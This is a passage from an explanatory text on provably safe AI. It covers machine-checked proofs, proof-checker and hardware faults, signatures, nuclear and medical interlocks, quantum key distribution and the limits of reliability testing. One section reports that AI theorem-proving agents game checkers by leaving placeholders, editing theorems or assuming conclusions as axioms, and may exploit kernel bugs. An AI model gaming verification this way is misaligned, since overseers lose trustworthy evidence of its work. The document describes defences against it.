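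Google DeepMind chose a smaller target and proved deeper properties. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proves security properties of libsignal, the reference implementation of the protocol that encrypts messages in the Signal app. The proofs apply to libsignal's machine code for 64-bit ARM chips. One property is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages. Another is post-compromise security, which means that a conversation becomes private again some time after an attacker has had access to a device. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean, which rest on about 26,000 trusted lines that specify the security properties and describe what each machine instruction does.

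A commenter on Schneier (2026), *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, asked who was going to read six million lines. Lean's kernel checks those, so a person only has to read the 26,000 lines, about 500 book pages. DeepMind had human experts review every specification.

The proof covers a small command-line program that uses libsignal to set up one-to-one conversations and exchange messages, as EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports. It does not cover key generation. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* lists further exclusions: group chats, the phone apps and attacks that exploit timing or power consumption. The theorems assume that the underlying ciphers and signatures are secure.

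As a check, the team put two long-fixed bugs back into test copies of the code and produced machine-checked proofs that each copy violated a security theorem. This is good evidence that the specification is not vacuous, since a theorem that holds for every program would have held for the faulty ones too.

These proofs all concern code that people wrote, in which each part has a purpose that a specification can express, rather than trained networks. A similar proof for the cart could show that its software reads the sensor correctly, adds up the products in one fixed order and never overwrites a weight. A practically sound verifier needs to know that order, and the proof would supply it. The proof wouldn't show which speed the network chooses at 2.1 m, because that depends on 1,185 numbers from training. A verifier such as α,β-CROWN would still have to analyse those. The new methods are more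 directly useful for shields and for the engines that enforce rules on language-model agents, because these are ordinary programs.

### Faults in proof checkers

All this work relies on the kernels of Rocq and Lean, which are programs and can have bugs. The worst bugs let someone prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows. For example, if 0 = 1, multiplying both sides by a − b gives 0 = a − b, so any two numbers are equal. Someone could then "prove" that the cart stops in time at any speed and any gap. In 2026, people working with AI systems found contradictions in both Rocq and Lean.

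*Coq Coq Correct!* (Sozeau, Boulier and colleagues, 2020) reports that people had found about one critical bug a year in Coq, the proof assistant now called Rocq. These bugs have rarely mattered, because a human mathematician is unlikely to exploit one by accident, and a correct theorem usually remains provable after the fix. An AI agent that tries thousands of ways to finish a proof, and is rewarded when the checker accepts one, is more likely to find a bug and exploit it.

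Agents already take easier shortcuts. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) describes proofs that compile but don't establish the original theorem, because the agent left a placeholder, edited the theorem or assumed the conclusion as a new axiom. The paper's reviewing procedure therefore compares the final theorem with the original and uses Lean to list the axioms the proof depends on. These mechanical checks catch the shortcuts without anyone having to read the proof.

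The main defence against a faulty kernel is to check the proof with a second one. Lean (2026) keeps its kernel small, and other people have written independent versions of it. A false proof would pass them all only if they all had the same bug. They are unlikely to share a coding error, but a mistake in the logic they all use could affect every version.

Lean's kernel also depends on the elaborator, which translates the Lean that people read into the more basic language that the kernel checks. An error in the elaborator could make the kernel check a different statement. The Ethereum Foundation lists the elaborator among the components that users typically have to trust. The list accompanies an account of gaps that people found around SP1 after a formal verification of it. SP1 is a system that issues cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly.

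### Chips that compute the wrong answer

A proof about machine code relies on a formal description of the chip, which can be wrong. Researchers who verified xv6, a small operating system for teaching, found a bug in their formal description of RISC-V while doing so. Even if the description is correct, an individual chip may not behave as described.

Computer memory stores each bit as a charge in a capacitor, and the capacitors sit in rows. If a program activates one row many thousands of times in quick succession, charge can leak from the neighbouring rows until a bit there flips. Security researchers call this Rowhammer. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to do it to the memory of an NVIDIA GPU. They produced eight bit flips on an A6000, a card many people use for machine learning, and showed that a program could damage another user's neural network on a shared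 GPU. A single flip reduced an image classifier's accuracy from about 80% to less than 1%.

One bit can do so much because of how floating point works. In the 16-bit format, a weight of 0.5 has the exponent −1, which the computer stores as the binary number 01110. If the first of these digits flips, the exponent becomes 15 and the weight becomes 32,768. A weight that large overwhelms everything else its unit adds up. For the cart, one such flip could mean full speed at every gap. The proof would still be correct, but it would no longer apply to the network in the cart's memory.

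Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that let the hardware restore any single flipped bit in a block. Lin and colleagues found that turning it on stopped their attack, but it slowed some machine-learning programs by up to 10% and took up about 6% of the memory.

A proof that a program is correct doesn't help when the processor makes the mistake. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) traced missing files at Facebook to one core of one processor. The core computed the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156, though it computed 1.1⁵² correctly. As a result, the program treated certain files as having a size of zero and didn't write them, and nothing reported an error.

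Processors like this are uncommon, and the reported figures count only the cases that were detected. Google engineers reported in *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) that they found a few such cores per several thousand machines. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*, tested more than a million processors at Alibaba and found that 3.61 in 10,000 computed something wrongly. If the same rate applied to the chips in a fleet of 10,000 carts, three or four carts would have a faulty one. GPUs have the same problem. In 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions and attributed six of them to silent data corruption (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024).

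Engineers can run the same calculation on two chips and stop the machine if the answers differ. The chips must add numbers in the same order, or harmless rounding differences will trigger false alarms. Two chips with the same design error would give the same wrong answer, and the comparison would miss it. How much this duplication reduces the probability of failure depends on how often both chips fail together.

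### Signatures on approved code

A proof about one program protects the cart only if the cart runs that program. Tegmark and Omohundro's proposed hardware would not run software that lacks a proof of compliance. Checking a 600,000-line proof on the chip would be demanding, so in a simpler design someone else checks the proof and signs the approved file. The signer computes a short fingerprint of the file and uses a secret key to turn it into a signature. The chip needs only a public key to check the signature.

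RSA, a classic scheme, works like this with unrealistically small numbers:

1. The signer publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps the number 7 secret.
2. To sign the fingerprint 2, the signer computes 2⁷ = 128 and divides by 33. The remainder, 29, is the signature.
3. The chip computes 29³ = 24,389 and divides by 33. The remainder is 2, which matches the fingerprint, so the chip accepts the file.

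A forger needs the secret 7. Anyone who notices that 33 = 3 × 11 can find it by computing (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20 and looking for a number whose product with 3 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20. Real keys use a number of more than 600 digits in place of 33. No published method factors such numbers in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer, but nobody has proved that such a method is impossible.

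Other signature schemes rest on other problems, and none has an unconditional proof of security. The chip can easily check whether a signature is valid, so if P equalled NP, meaning that every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve, forging a signature would be easy too. An unconditional proof of security would therefore also prove that P and NP differ, settling one of the largest open questions in mathematics.

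An assumption can also hold for one kind of computer and fail for another. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a method that would let a large enough quantum computer quickly factor the numbers used in RSA, and so forge RSA signatures. In August 2024 the American standards agency NIST published two signature standards meant to withstand quantum computers, but these also rely on unproved assumptions. ML-DSA assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard. SLH-DSA assumes that nobody can find a file that produces a given fingerprint.

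If a machine accepts only signed software, an attacker who breaks the signature scheme could install any policy. The theorems about the approved policy would still be true, but they wouldn't apply to the one the attacker installed. The designers can reduce this risk by requiring two signatures whose security depends on unrelated problems. They can eliminate it by keeping the approved program in memory that nobody can rewrite, but then someone has to visit the cart for every update.

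### Smith, Fetzer and their critics

Philosophers and computer scientists argued about this gap long before anyone tried to verify a neural network. Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) opens with an American early-warning station in Greenland that reported a Soviet missile attack in October 1960 because its radar had picked up the rising moon. Smith argues that a computer system involves a program, a model of the world and the world itself. A proof of correctness relates the program to a specification written in terms of the model. No proof relates the model to the world, because the world isn't a formal object. Every model must also leave things out, but a machine acts on the world itself, including the parts the model omits.

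Smith located the gap outside the machine, but James Fetzer found another inside it in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He was replying to Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis, who had argued in 1979 that program proofs would never be convincing because they are long and dull and no community of mathematicians would read them. Fetzer thought this was irrelevant, because even a flawless proof would be about an abstract program rather than the physical machine that runs it.

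Fetzer's argument depends on what an instruction such as "add these two numbers and store the result" means. For an abstract machine, the result is the sum by definition, so conclusions about programs can follow by logic alone. For a physical machine, the claim that the result will be the sum is a prediction about what some circuits will do, and only observation can support it. Fetzer concluded that verification as a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility". The core at Facebook that returned 0 for 1.1⁵³ is the sort of case he had in mind.

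Ten computer scientists called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" in a joint letter. They complained mainly that he had attacked a claim that people in the field didn't make. They saw verification as one of several ways to make software more reliable, and thought that discouraging it could lead to deaths. John Dobson and Brian Randell were more sympathetic. In *Program Verification: Public Image and Private Reality* (1989), they suggested that researchers knew the limits of their proofs but that the public often didn't, partly because of words like "verified" and "correct".

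Jon Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, treated the dispute as one case of a general question about applied mathematics. An engineer's calculation that a bridge will hold is also a proof about a model. Such calculations are still worth making, but it is a mistake to confuse the model with the bridge.

Fetzer's logical point still stands, and these replies mostly concede it. It is less damaging than his conclusion suggests, because a proof can replace a doubtful prediction with a much safer one. Before the proof, someone who trusts Signal's code has to believe that a large and intricate program has no security bug of a certain kind. Afterwards, they have to believe that 26,000 lines are right, that Lean's kernel works and that ARM chips follow their manual, an assumption that billions of devices test every day. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis's objection holds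 up less well today, because a computer can now check 6.5 million lines that nobody will ever read.

Dobson and Randell's worry about public image was well founded. In the 1980s a British defence laboratory designed VIPER, a microprocessor for safety-critical equipment, and promoted its design as proven. Avra Cohn of Cambridge, who carried out much of the proof, warned in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989) that one can verify a description of a chip but not the chip itself. Her own proof also covered only descriptions well above the level of the circuits. Charter Technologies, which had bought a licence to sell VIPER, sued the Ministry of Defence in 1991 over what the word "proof" had led it to expect. The company went into liquidation before a court heard the case.

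## What a physical constraint guarantees

Some advocates of provably safe AI want more than a proof about a model. Tegmark, in *Provably Safe AI*, asks for systems in which harm is impossible "according to the laws of physics", because even a superintelligent adversary can't break those laws. His examples are an adversary that hacks nuclear codes to start a war and one that creates a pandemic. Physical constraints can be more dependable than software. But people use "physical constraint" for both laws of nature and equipment that relies on them, and equipment can break.

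### Laws, barriers, theorems and software rules

Someone who says that the delivery cart "cannot" hit the wall may have any of four things in mind.

A law of nature is a regularity without exceptions, such as conservation of energy, which keeps a cart with no source of energy parked.

A physical barrier is something people build so that the laws of nature produce a particular result. Examples include a steel post in front of a wall and a fuse that melts when a motor draws too much current.

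A theorem follows from its assumptions by logic, as in the cart's safety proof.

A software rule is an instruction that a computer has to carry out every time, such as the shield's check on each speed the policy proposes.

| | Does anything have to enforce it? | Can someone switch it off or alter it? | Does someone have to specify what it prevents? | Can it fail even if our theory is right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
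| Law of nature | No | No | No | No |
| Physical barrier | Yes, its parts | Yes, usually on site | Yes | Yes, if a part breaks |
| Theorem | No | No | Yes, in its statement | No, but it may not apply to the machine |
| Software rule | Yes, a running computer | Yes, often remotely | Yes | Yes, through a bug or a hardware fault |

Conservation of energy applies to every cart, including one with worn brakes, while a theorem about a learned policy applies only to carts that fit its assumptions. People may compare theorems with physical laws because they lead to similar conclusions.

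A law is also distinct from our current statement of it. Chemists once thought that reactions conserve mass exactly, but a reaction that gives off heat loses a tiny amount of mass. The chemists had misstated the law, but these reactions didn't violate any actual law.

### Do laws govern events or summarise them?

Philosophers disagree about what a law of nature is. On one view, laws govern events. Tim Maudlin argues in *The Metaphysics within Physics* (2007) that they are a basic feature of the world and produce its later states from its earlier ones. On another view, developed by David Lewis, laws only summarise events. A complete list of everything that ever happens could be condensed into a few principles in many ways, and the laws are the principles that best combine simplicity with information about the list. On this view, "energy is conserved" is a law because it is simple and very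 informative.

Critics of Lewis object that a law can't explain events if it only summarizes them. His defenders reply that nobody has made clear what laws would add to the pattern of events by governing it. They also doubt that governing laws would make the future more certain, since a law that has governed events until today might, for all we can observe, stop tomorrow.

The disagreement hardly matters to an engineer, since neither view gives a reason to change a design. Both sides agree that a true law has no exceptions, accept the same experiments as evidence for it, and make the same predictions about the cart.

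Both sides also distinguish laws from accidents, and this distinction does matter for safety. There is probably no solid gold sphere a mile wide in the universe, but no physical law rules one out. A sphere of enriched uranium that size is impossible, because it would explode long before anyone finished it. Similarly, a cart may never hit a wall in its working life, but that regularity could be accidental, and the next cart of the same design might crash.

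### Laws limit quantities and processes

Conservation of energy keeps the total energy of an isolated system constant. Relativity limits the speed of any signal to about 300,000 km/s. The second law of thermodynamics rules out heat flowing from a cold body to a hot one with no other change. None of these laws is defined in terms of harm, which depends on what people need. The same dose of radiation can cure or kill someone, depending on where it hits the body.

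A limit on energy is probably the closest that a physical law comes to preventing harm. Suppose the cart has a mass of 50 kg, so it carries 100 joules of kinetic energy at 2 m/s. If the designers replace its battery with a capacitor that holds only 10 joules, no policy can drive it faster than 0.63 m/s on a level floor between charges. But if the floor drops by 2 cm, gravity adds almost another 10 joules. The speed limit therefore depends on the law, a level floor and a small capacitor, and someone could change the floor or the capacitor.

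Tegmark's examples work the same way. Missiles and viruses both obey the laws of physics, so those laws alone don't rule out a nuclear war or a pandemic. A demonstration that harm is physically impossible has to take the form

laws of nature ∧ arrangement of equipment → no harm

In practice, "safe by physics" nearly always means safe as long as some barrier is intact, and that barrier is a physical arrangement that can change.

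### A reactor that limits its own power

General Atomics developed the TRIGA, a small research reactor, in the 1950s. The physicist Freeman Dyson, who worked on it, recalls that Edward Teller wanted a reactor so safe that schoolchildren could play with the controls without blowing it up. Dyson's solution was fuel that weakens the chain reaction as it heats up.

A chain reaction continues because each uranium nucleus that splits releases neutrons, which can split others. Slow neutrons do this best, and hydrogen is good at slowing them. In many research reactors the hydrogen is in the cooling water, which warms up only after the fuel does. TRIGA fuel contains its own hydrogen, in an alloy of uranium and zirconium hydride. IAEA's *TRIGA Reactor Characteristics*, a training text, explains what happens when it gets hot:

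1. The hydrogen atoms vibrate more. Each can pass energy to a neutron in steps of 0.14 electronvolts, over five times the energy of a typical slow neutron.
2. The faster neutrons travel further before a nucleus absorbs them, so more of them escape from the fuel into the water.
3. The water slows them again and captures many of them, so fewer nuclei split and the power falls.

Two smaller effects of heating also reduce the power. All this happens almost at once, because the uranium and the hydrogen heat up together.

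A short calculation shows how the reactor stops a surge. Reactivity measures how strongly the chain reaction is growing. About 0.7% of the neutrons appear with a delay, and operators call a reactivity of 0.7% one dollar. Above one dollar, the reaction can grow without waiting for the delayed neutrons, and its power multiplies within milliseconds. Let ρ be the reactivity above one dollar, θ the rise in the fuel's temperature, α the reactivity lost per degree, ℓ the average lifetime of a neutron and C the heat that warms the fuel by one degree. The pulse is too short for much heat to escape, so the power P follows

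dP/dt = P(ρ − αθ)/ℓ and dθ/dt = P/C

The power grows until θ reaches ρ/α, then falls. Dividing the first equation by the second and integrating gives

P = C(ρθ − αθ²/2)/ℓ

if the power starts near zero. It returns to zero when θ = 2ρ/α, so the fuel's final temperature rise is twice its rise at the peak.

The IAEA text describes a January 2003 pulse in which operators suddenly added $1.994 of reactivity. With the text's typical values for α and ℓ, the formulas predict an average temperature rise of about 140 °C and a pulse about 21.6 milliseconds wide at half its height. The measured width was 21.7 milliseconds. The power peaked at 523 megawatts, about 2,000 times the steady power of a typical small TRIGA, but the whole pulse released only about 3.5 kilowatt-hours. The highest recorded fuel temperature was 259 °C, which is consistent with the prediction because some of the fuel heats up more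 than average.

Reactors with other fuel tolerate much less added reactivity. In tests in Idaho, $2.40 of reactivity damaged fuel plates made of uranium and aluminium, and $3.60 violently destroyed the core. Standard TRIGA fuel withstands repeated pulses of $4.00. The first TRIGA ran from May 1958 until 1997, according to General Atomics' *TRIGA® Advantages*. *Transient Behavior of TRIGA, a Zirconium-Hydride, Water-Moderated Reactor* (Stone, Sleeper and colleagues, 1959) reports early tests that reached 250 megawatts with no boiling detected.

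No sensor has to detect the surge, and nobody in the control room can switch the effect off. But the effect is still a barrier rather than a law, because the final temperature rises in proportion to the inserted reactivity ρ, and enough of it would overheat even this fuel. In *Fuel Elements for Pulsed TRIGA® Research Reactors*, Simnad, Foushee and West (1976) state the design goal as surviving the sudden insertion of all the excess reactivity available in the core, so people still have to limit that excess.

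The barrier has also failed in a way its designers didn't expect. In September 1976, staff at Texas A&M University found three damaged fuel elements in their TRIGA, which used a newer, more highly enriched fuel. They found two more in 1983. The university's *NSCR Post Damage Pulse Test Program for a Full FLIP TRIGA Core* (1983) reports that the reactor had made 539 pulses of $2.00 or more before the first discovery. None of the damaged elements leaked radioactive material.

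The reactor had not exceeded any safety limit, and it took years to find the cause of the damage. Wilson (1989), who worked at a similar reactor at Washington State University, summarises the explanation. During long runs at steady power, hydrogen slowly migrates from the hot centre of a fuel rod towards the cooler edge. The edge becomes the hottest part during a pulse, and the extra hydrogen there built up enough pressure to open microscopic holes, which grew with each pulse until the fuel swelled and bent. Damage began at about 874 °C, so the new limit for pulses is 830 °C, where the hydrogen pressure is about half as high. All of this was consistent with the known laws of physics, but the engineers' model of the fuel had left out the migration.

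A simpler mistake happened at the University of Texas at Austin, where staff loaded two aluminium-clad elements into the core in January 2022 and discovered this only in October, after the reactor had run with them (Charlton, Whaley and Terry, 2022, *14-Day Report*). According to the IAEA text, the fuel in such elements changes its crystal structure and volume at about 530 °C, whereas the fuel in steel-clad ones is stable well above 1,000 °C. *Unlicensed Aluminum Fuel Event at The University of Texas* (Whaley, 2023) concludes that the fuel stayed within its temperature limit during steady operation, and treats the event as a failure of administrative controls. A TRIGA's ability to protect itself without human help therefore depends on people having loaded the right fuel.

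### Interlocks replaced by software

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), could treat patients with either electrons or X-rays. To produce X-rays, it aimed an electron beam about 100 times as strong as the one used for electron treatment at a metal target, which a turntable had to move into place first. If the strong beam came on without the target in place, the patient would receive a massive overdose.

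The earlier Therac-20 had protective circuits and mechanical interlocks that guarded against this independently of the computer. A simple interlock could route the beam's power through a contact that closes only when the target is in place. In the Therac-25, AECL relied much more on software for these checks. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses, and at least three died as a result. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

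Two of the overdoses happened at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, in 1986. An operator typed "x" for X-rays instead of "e" for electrons and quickly corrected the mistake. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software did not register corrections made during that time. The screen showed the right treatment, but the machine was set up partly for X-rays and partly for electrons. The first patient received an estimated 165 to 250 gray in less than a second, compared with about 2 gray in a normal session. The machine displayed an obscure error code and reported a dose far too low, so the operator turned the beam on again.

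A different bug caused the last accident, in Yakima, Washington. The software checked the turntable's position only if a variable was not zero. To make it nonzero, the program added 1 on every pass through a set-up routine. The variable occupied one byte, which can hold 0 to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to 0 and the program skipped the check. If the operator pressed a button at that moment, the beam could come on with the turntable in the wrong place. Setting the variable to a fixed nonzero number instead of adding 1 would have prevented this.

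The Therac-20's software had the same editing bug as the machine in Tyler. Students learning to use a Therac-20 at the University of Chicago kept blowing its fuses, and a physicist there eventually traced this to the bug. It did no worse damage because the machine's protective circuits cut off the beam.

Hardware isn't always more reliable than software. A contact can weld itself shut, and a technician can bypass an interlock. After an overdose in Ontario in 1985, AECL suspected a faulty switch on the Therac-25's turntable. It redesigned that part and announced that the machine was at least five orders of magnitude safer, although it hadn't been able to reproduce the fault. Four more patients then received overdoses. The Therac-20 had protected its patients with a second safeguard that didn't share the software's bugs. AECL eventually added independent hardware to the Therac-25, including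 a circuit that could shut the beam off after a single pulse.

### Keys protected by quantum mechanics

Encryption usually relies on the difficulty of a calculation. Quantum key distribution relies on a law of physics instead. Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard published the first scheme in 1984. Two people, by convention Alice and Bob, create a shared secret key like this:

1. Alice sends Bob single particles of light (photons). For each one, she picks a random bit and encodes it in the photon's polarisation, using either a straight pair of directions (0° and 90°) or a diagonal pair (45° and 135°), also at random.
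2. Bob measures each photon with a randomly chosen pair. If he picks Alice's pair, he gets her bit. If he picks the other, his result is random.
3. They announce publicly which pairs they used, but not the bits, and keep only the bits for which the pairs match.
4. They compare a sample of these bits. If there are too many errors, they discard the key.

Suppose an eavesdropper, Eve, measures each photon and sends Bob a replacement. She picks the wrong pair half the time, and Bob's bit is then wrong half the time, so a quarter of the bits in the sample disagree. If Alice and Bob compare 100 bits, Eve's chance of causing no errors is 0.75¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 10 trillion.

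Eve can't avoid this by copying the photons and measuring the copies later. If |0⟩ and |1⟩ are the two straight polarisations, a copier would turn |0⟩ into |00⟩ and |1⟩ into |11⟩. Quantum mechanics is linear, so the same machine would turn the diagonal polarisation |0⟩ + |1⟩ into |00⟩ + |11⟩. Two copies of the diagonal photon would be |00⟩ + |01⟩ + |10⟩ + |11⟩, which is a different state. So Eve can't copy both kinds of photon, whatever technology she has.

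In 2010 Lars Lydersen and colleagues showed how to obtain the whole key from two commercial systems without causing noticeable errors. They didn't need to copy a photon. Bob's detectors were meant to respond to single photons, but continuous bright light blinded them. They then behaved like ordinary light meters that register only pulses above a certain strength. The attack works as follows:

- Eve measures Alice's photon and sends Bob a bright pulse with the polarisation she found, slightly stronger than his detectors need.
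- If Bob measures with the same pair as Eve, the whole pulse reaches one detector, which registers the bit that Eve has.
- If he measures with the other pair, each detector gets half the pulse. Neither registers anything, and Bob assumes that the photon got lost in the fibre, which happens all the time.

Bob therefore records only bits that Eve already knows, and her measurements cause no extra errors. In 2011 Ilja Gerhardt and colleagues carried out a complete attack of this kind on a 290-metre fibre link in Singapore and obtained the entire key.

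Quantum mechanics and the security proofs were both correct. The proofs assumed detectors that respond to single photons, and the real detectors stopped doing so under bright light. Quantum mechanics prevented Eve from copying photons, but keeping the key secret also required Bob's equipment to match the model in the proofs.

Physicists have since developed schemes that assume much less. In 2012 Hoi-Kwong Lo, Marcos Curty and Bing Qi proposed one in which Alice and Bob both send photons to a detector between them, which Eve may control completely. Device-independent schemes go further. They assume almost nothing about how the devices work inside, and infer security from statistical correlations that only quantum systems can produce. In 2022 a team at Oxford used one to create a 95,628-bit key in about eight hours. Alice and Bob must still make choices that Eve can't predict, keep their laboratories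 from leaking the key, and be able to tell each other's messages from Eve's.

### How well are the laws known?

A barrier can also fail because our theory of physics is wrong. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, uses this possibility to argue against provably safe AI. Real computers obey physical law, and our best understanding of it sometimes changes radically, so a safety proof based on today's physics might become irrelevant at the next revision. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, adds that the problem affects even statements about an AI's internal states, because those states exist in physical hardware.

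Steve Omohundro answers such objections by citing the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021) that physicists already know the basic laws behind everyday life. Carroll calls these laws the Core Theory. They combine the Standard Model of particle physics with Einstein's theory of gravity, but don't cover the centres of black holes or the beginning of the universe. As Omohundro summarises it, the theory holds for energies below about 10¹¹ electronvolts, away from extremely strong gravity. Chemical bonds involve less than 10 electronvolts, well below that limit.

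Carroll thinks the Core Theory is more secure than Newton's theory was because it is an effective field theory, a kind of theory that specifies its own range of validity. Undiscovered heavy particles would affect events at a much lower energy E only slightly, typically in proportion to (E/M)², where M is the energy needed to create them. For chemistry, with E at 10 electronvolts and M above 10¹¹ electronvolts, the effect is less than one part in 10²⁰. Light particles that interact noticeably with ordinary matter should already have appeared in experiments. Newton's theory looked secure for two centuries but came with no such limits, and astronomers learned where it fails only when Mercury's orbit didn't quite match it.

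Revisions of physics also tend to leave well-tested predictions nearly unchanged. Relativity changes the cart's 2 m stopping distance by less than the width of a proton. Goertzel is right that a proof about a machine depends on physics being right, but this seems to be one of its safer assumptions. The swollen fuel in Texas, the overdoses and the blinded detectors all involved physics that people already understood.

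A hostile superintelligence might look for conditions in which the theory fails. Omohundro accepts this and wants designers to be able to update their systems as physics improves. He also points out that such conditions are hard to create. CERN's largest accelerator, which goes beyond Carroll's limit, needs a ring 27 km long. A critic replied that cosmic rays naturally bring much higher energies to Earth. The most energetic one Omohundro mentions had 3 × 10²⁰ electronvolts. But cosmic rays have struck the Earth throughout its history, so their effects are already part of the environment in which people test machines.

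The same critic raised a better objection: nobody can calculate most everyday events from quantum field theory, so a conflict between those events and the theory could go unnoticed. Engineers use different approximations for optical fibres, friction and semiconductors, and they justify many of these by experiment. The critic argued that someone who knew only the fundamental theory, and had never seen water freeze, would have no idea how it freezes under pressure, when it can form unusual crystals such as ice VII.

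Another participant, who had worked on simulations of molecules, defended a narrower claim. A computer with unlimited power, given only the known laws, would calculate the correct freezing point. He supported this one level at a time:

- Supercomputers can calculate the mass of a proton quite well from the theory of quarks. An oxygen nucleus is still too complicated, but physicists understand why its quarks group into protons and neutrons.
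- The theory of electrons and light is extremely accurate. Two very different ways of measuring its central constant agree to about one part in 100 million.
- Simulations of many atoms, with no adjustable numbers, reproduce some properties of real materials.

The critic might suspect that researchers adjust such simulations until they match experiments. The defender answered that for decades the standard method for semiconductors underestimated an important property, the band gap. This error was well known, and it would have disappeared if researchers had been adjusting their results.

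Both can be right. Carroll claims that the basic laws are known in this range, not that anyone can derive the behaviour of water or a cart from them, and the defender agreed that formal verification has to rely on approximations. A proof about a real machine therefore starts from measured properties such as braking power or the strength of steel. These properties are less certain than the Core Theory and can change as parts wear out.

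Some conclusions do follow from a law without a long chain of approximations. Omohundro gives the example of a mass on a spring. If no energy enters or leaves the system, its energy E = mv²/2 + kx²/2 stays constant, where x is the distance from the resting point and k is the stiffness of the spring. We therefore know, without simulating the motion, that the mass can never move further than √(2E/k) from that point. With 2 joules and a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, the limit is 20 cm, as long as the spring obeys the formula. Another critic doubted that anyone would find such a simple quantity for a mind built from neural networks. Omohundro agreed that the behaviour of intelligent systems is hard to predict in detail, and proposed putting provable constraints around them instead.

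## How small a failure probability can be shown

Engineers need a measure of reliability to compare a proven limit with a physical one. They generally use the probability of failure, either per hour of operation or per demand (an occasion when a safety system has to act). For the most dangerous failures, the acceptable probability is too small for any feasible test to confirm.

### One failure in a billion hours

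The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls a failure catastrophic if it would kill more than one person, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Its guidance for makers of large aircraft, *AC 25.1309-1B*, sets the acceptable probability of each such failure at about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The International Federation of Airworthiness traces this figure to a target of less than one accident from system failures in 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. If a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that probability, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

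The target is less extreme than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even at the target failure rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of such a failure, and each aircraft has many systems that could fail.

The FAA doesn't accept a calculated failure probability of 10⁻⁹ as enough by itself. If experience suggests that the failure can happen, a low calculated probability doesn't make it acceptable. The FAA also doesn't allow any single failure to be catastrophic, with narrow exceptions such as failures that are physically implausible.

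### Why testing falls short

A system that fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour has a probability of e^(−λt) of running for t hours without failing. To be 95% confident that the rate is below λ, testers need a clean record so long that a system with rate λ would achieve it only 5% of the time:

e^(−λt) = 0.05, so t = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3/λ

Showing a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. If the system fails once, the requirement rises to about 540,000 years. Testing many copies at once shortens the test, but not enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would appear after 114 years on average, and they note that the budget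 rarely allows more than ten copies.

Simulation is much faster. A thousand computers that each simulate flight a thousand times faster than real time would get through three billion hours in about four months. But the result applies to real flight only if the simulator is right about the rare events that matter. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) makes the similar point that once there is enough computing power that the number of tests is no longer the limit, doubts about the test equipment and the program that judges the results become more important.

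Prior knowledge can't easily fill the gap either. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini analysed an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, this observer should give the program a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of surviving another t hours. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program therefore has only an even chance of surviving another 1,000, by this observer's estimate. To conclude after 1,000 hours that the program will probably last a million, an observer has to start out believing roughly the same thing.

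Fixing bugs as they appear also has diminishing returns, because the most frequent ones appear first. Butler and Finelli looked at an experiment in which successive fixes reduced a program's failure rate from 98% of inputs to under 0.1%. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of these bugs alone would take about 340,000 years. A fix can also introduce a new fault. For a learned policy, the fix is usually more training, which can change the policy's behaviour anywhere, so the hours it completed before the change are only weak evidence of its reliability afterwards.

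### Why two good systems may fail together

If two systems each fail on one input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both fail on one in a million. Engineers rely on this calculation for hardware that wears out. It can be badly wrong for design faults, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that each system fails independently on a tenth of the hard ones and never on the rest. Each still fails on one input in 1,000. But both fail on 1% of the hard inputs, which is one input in 10,000 overall, a hundred times as often as the first calculation predicts.

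Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson that tested 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independent programs would have. Two networks trained on similar data would probably also share many hard cases. Testing can reveal such dependence when joint failures are common, but cannot rule it out when they are very rare. If two systems fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing will probably not show it.

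Aviation relies heavily on what the FAA calls development assurance, a disciplined process for finding errors in requirements, design and code that is stricter where an error would do more harm. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that there was little hard evidence of how well such practices work. They also argued that careful development supports the claim that the software has no dangerous fault at all, but doesn't directly support any particular tiny failure rate.

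### A monitor that may be perfect

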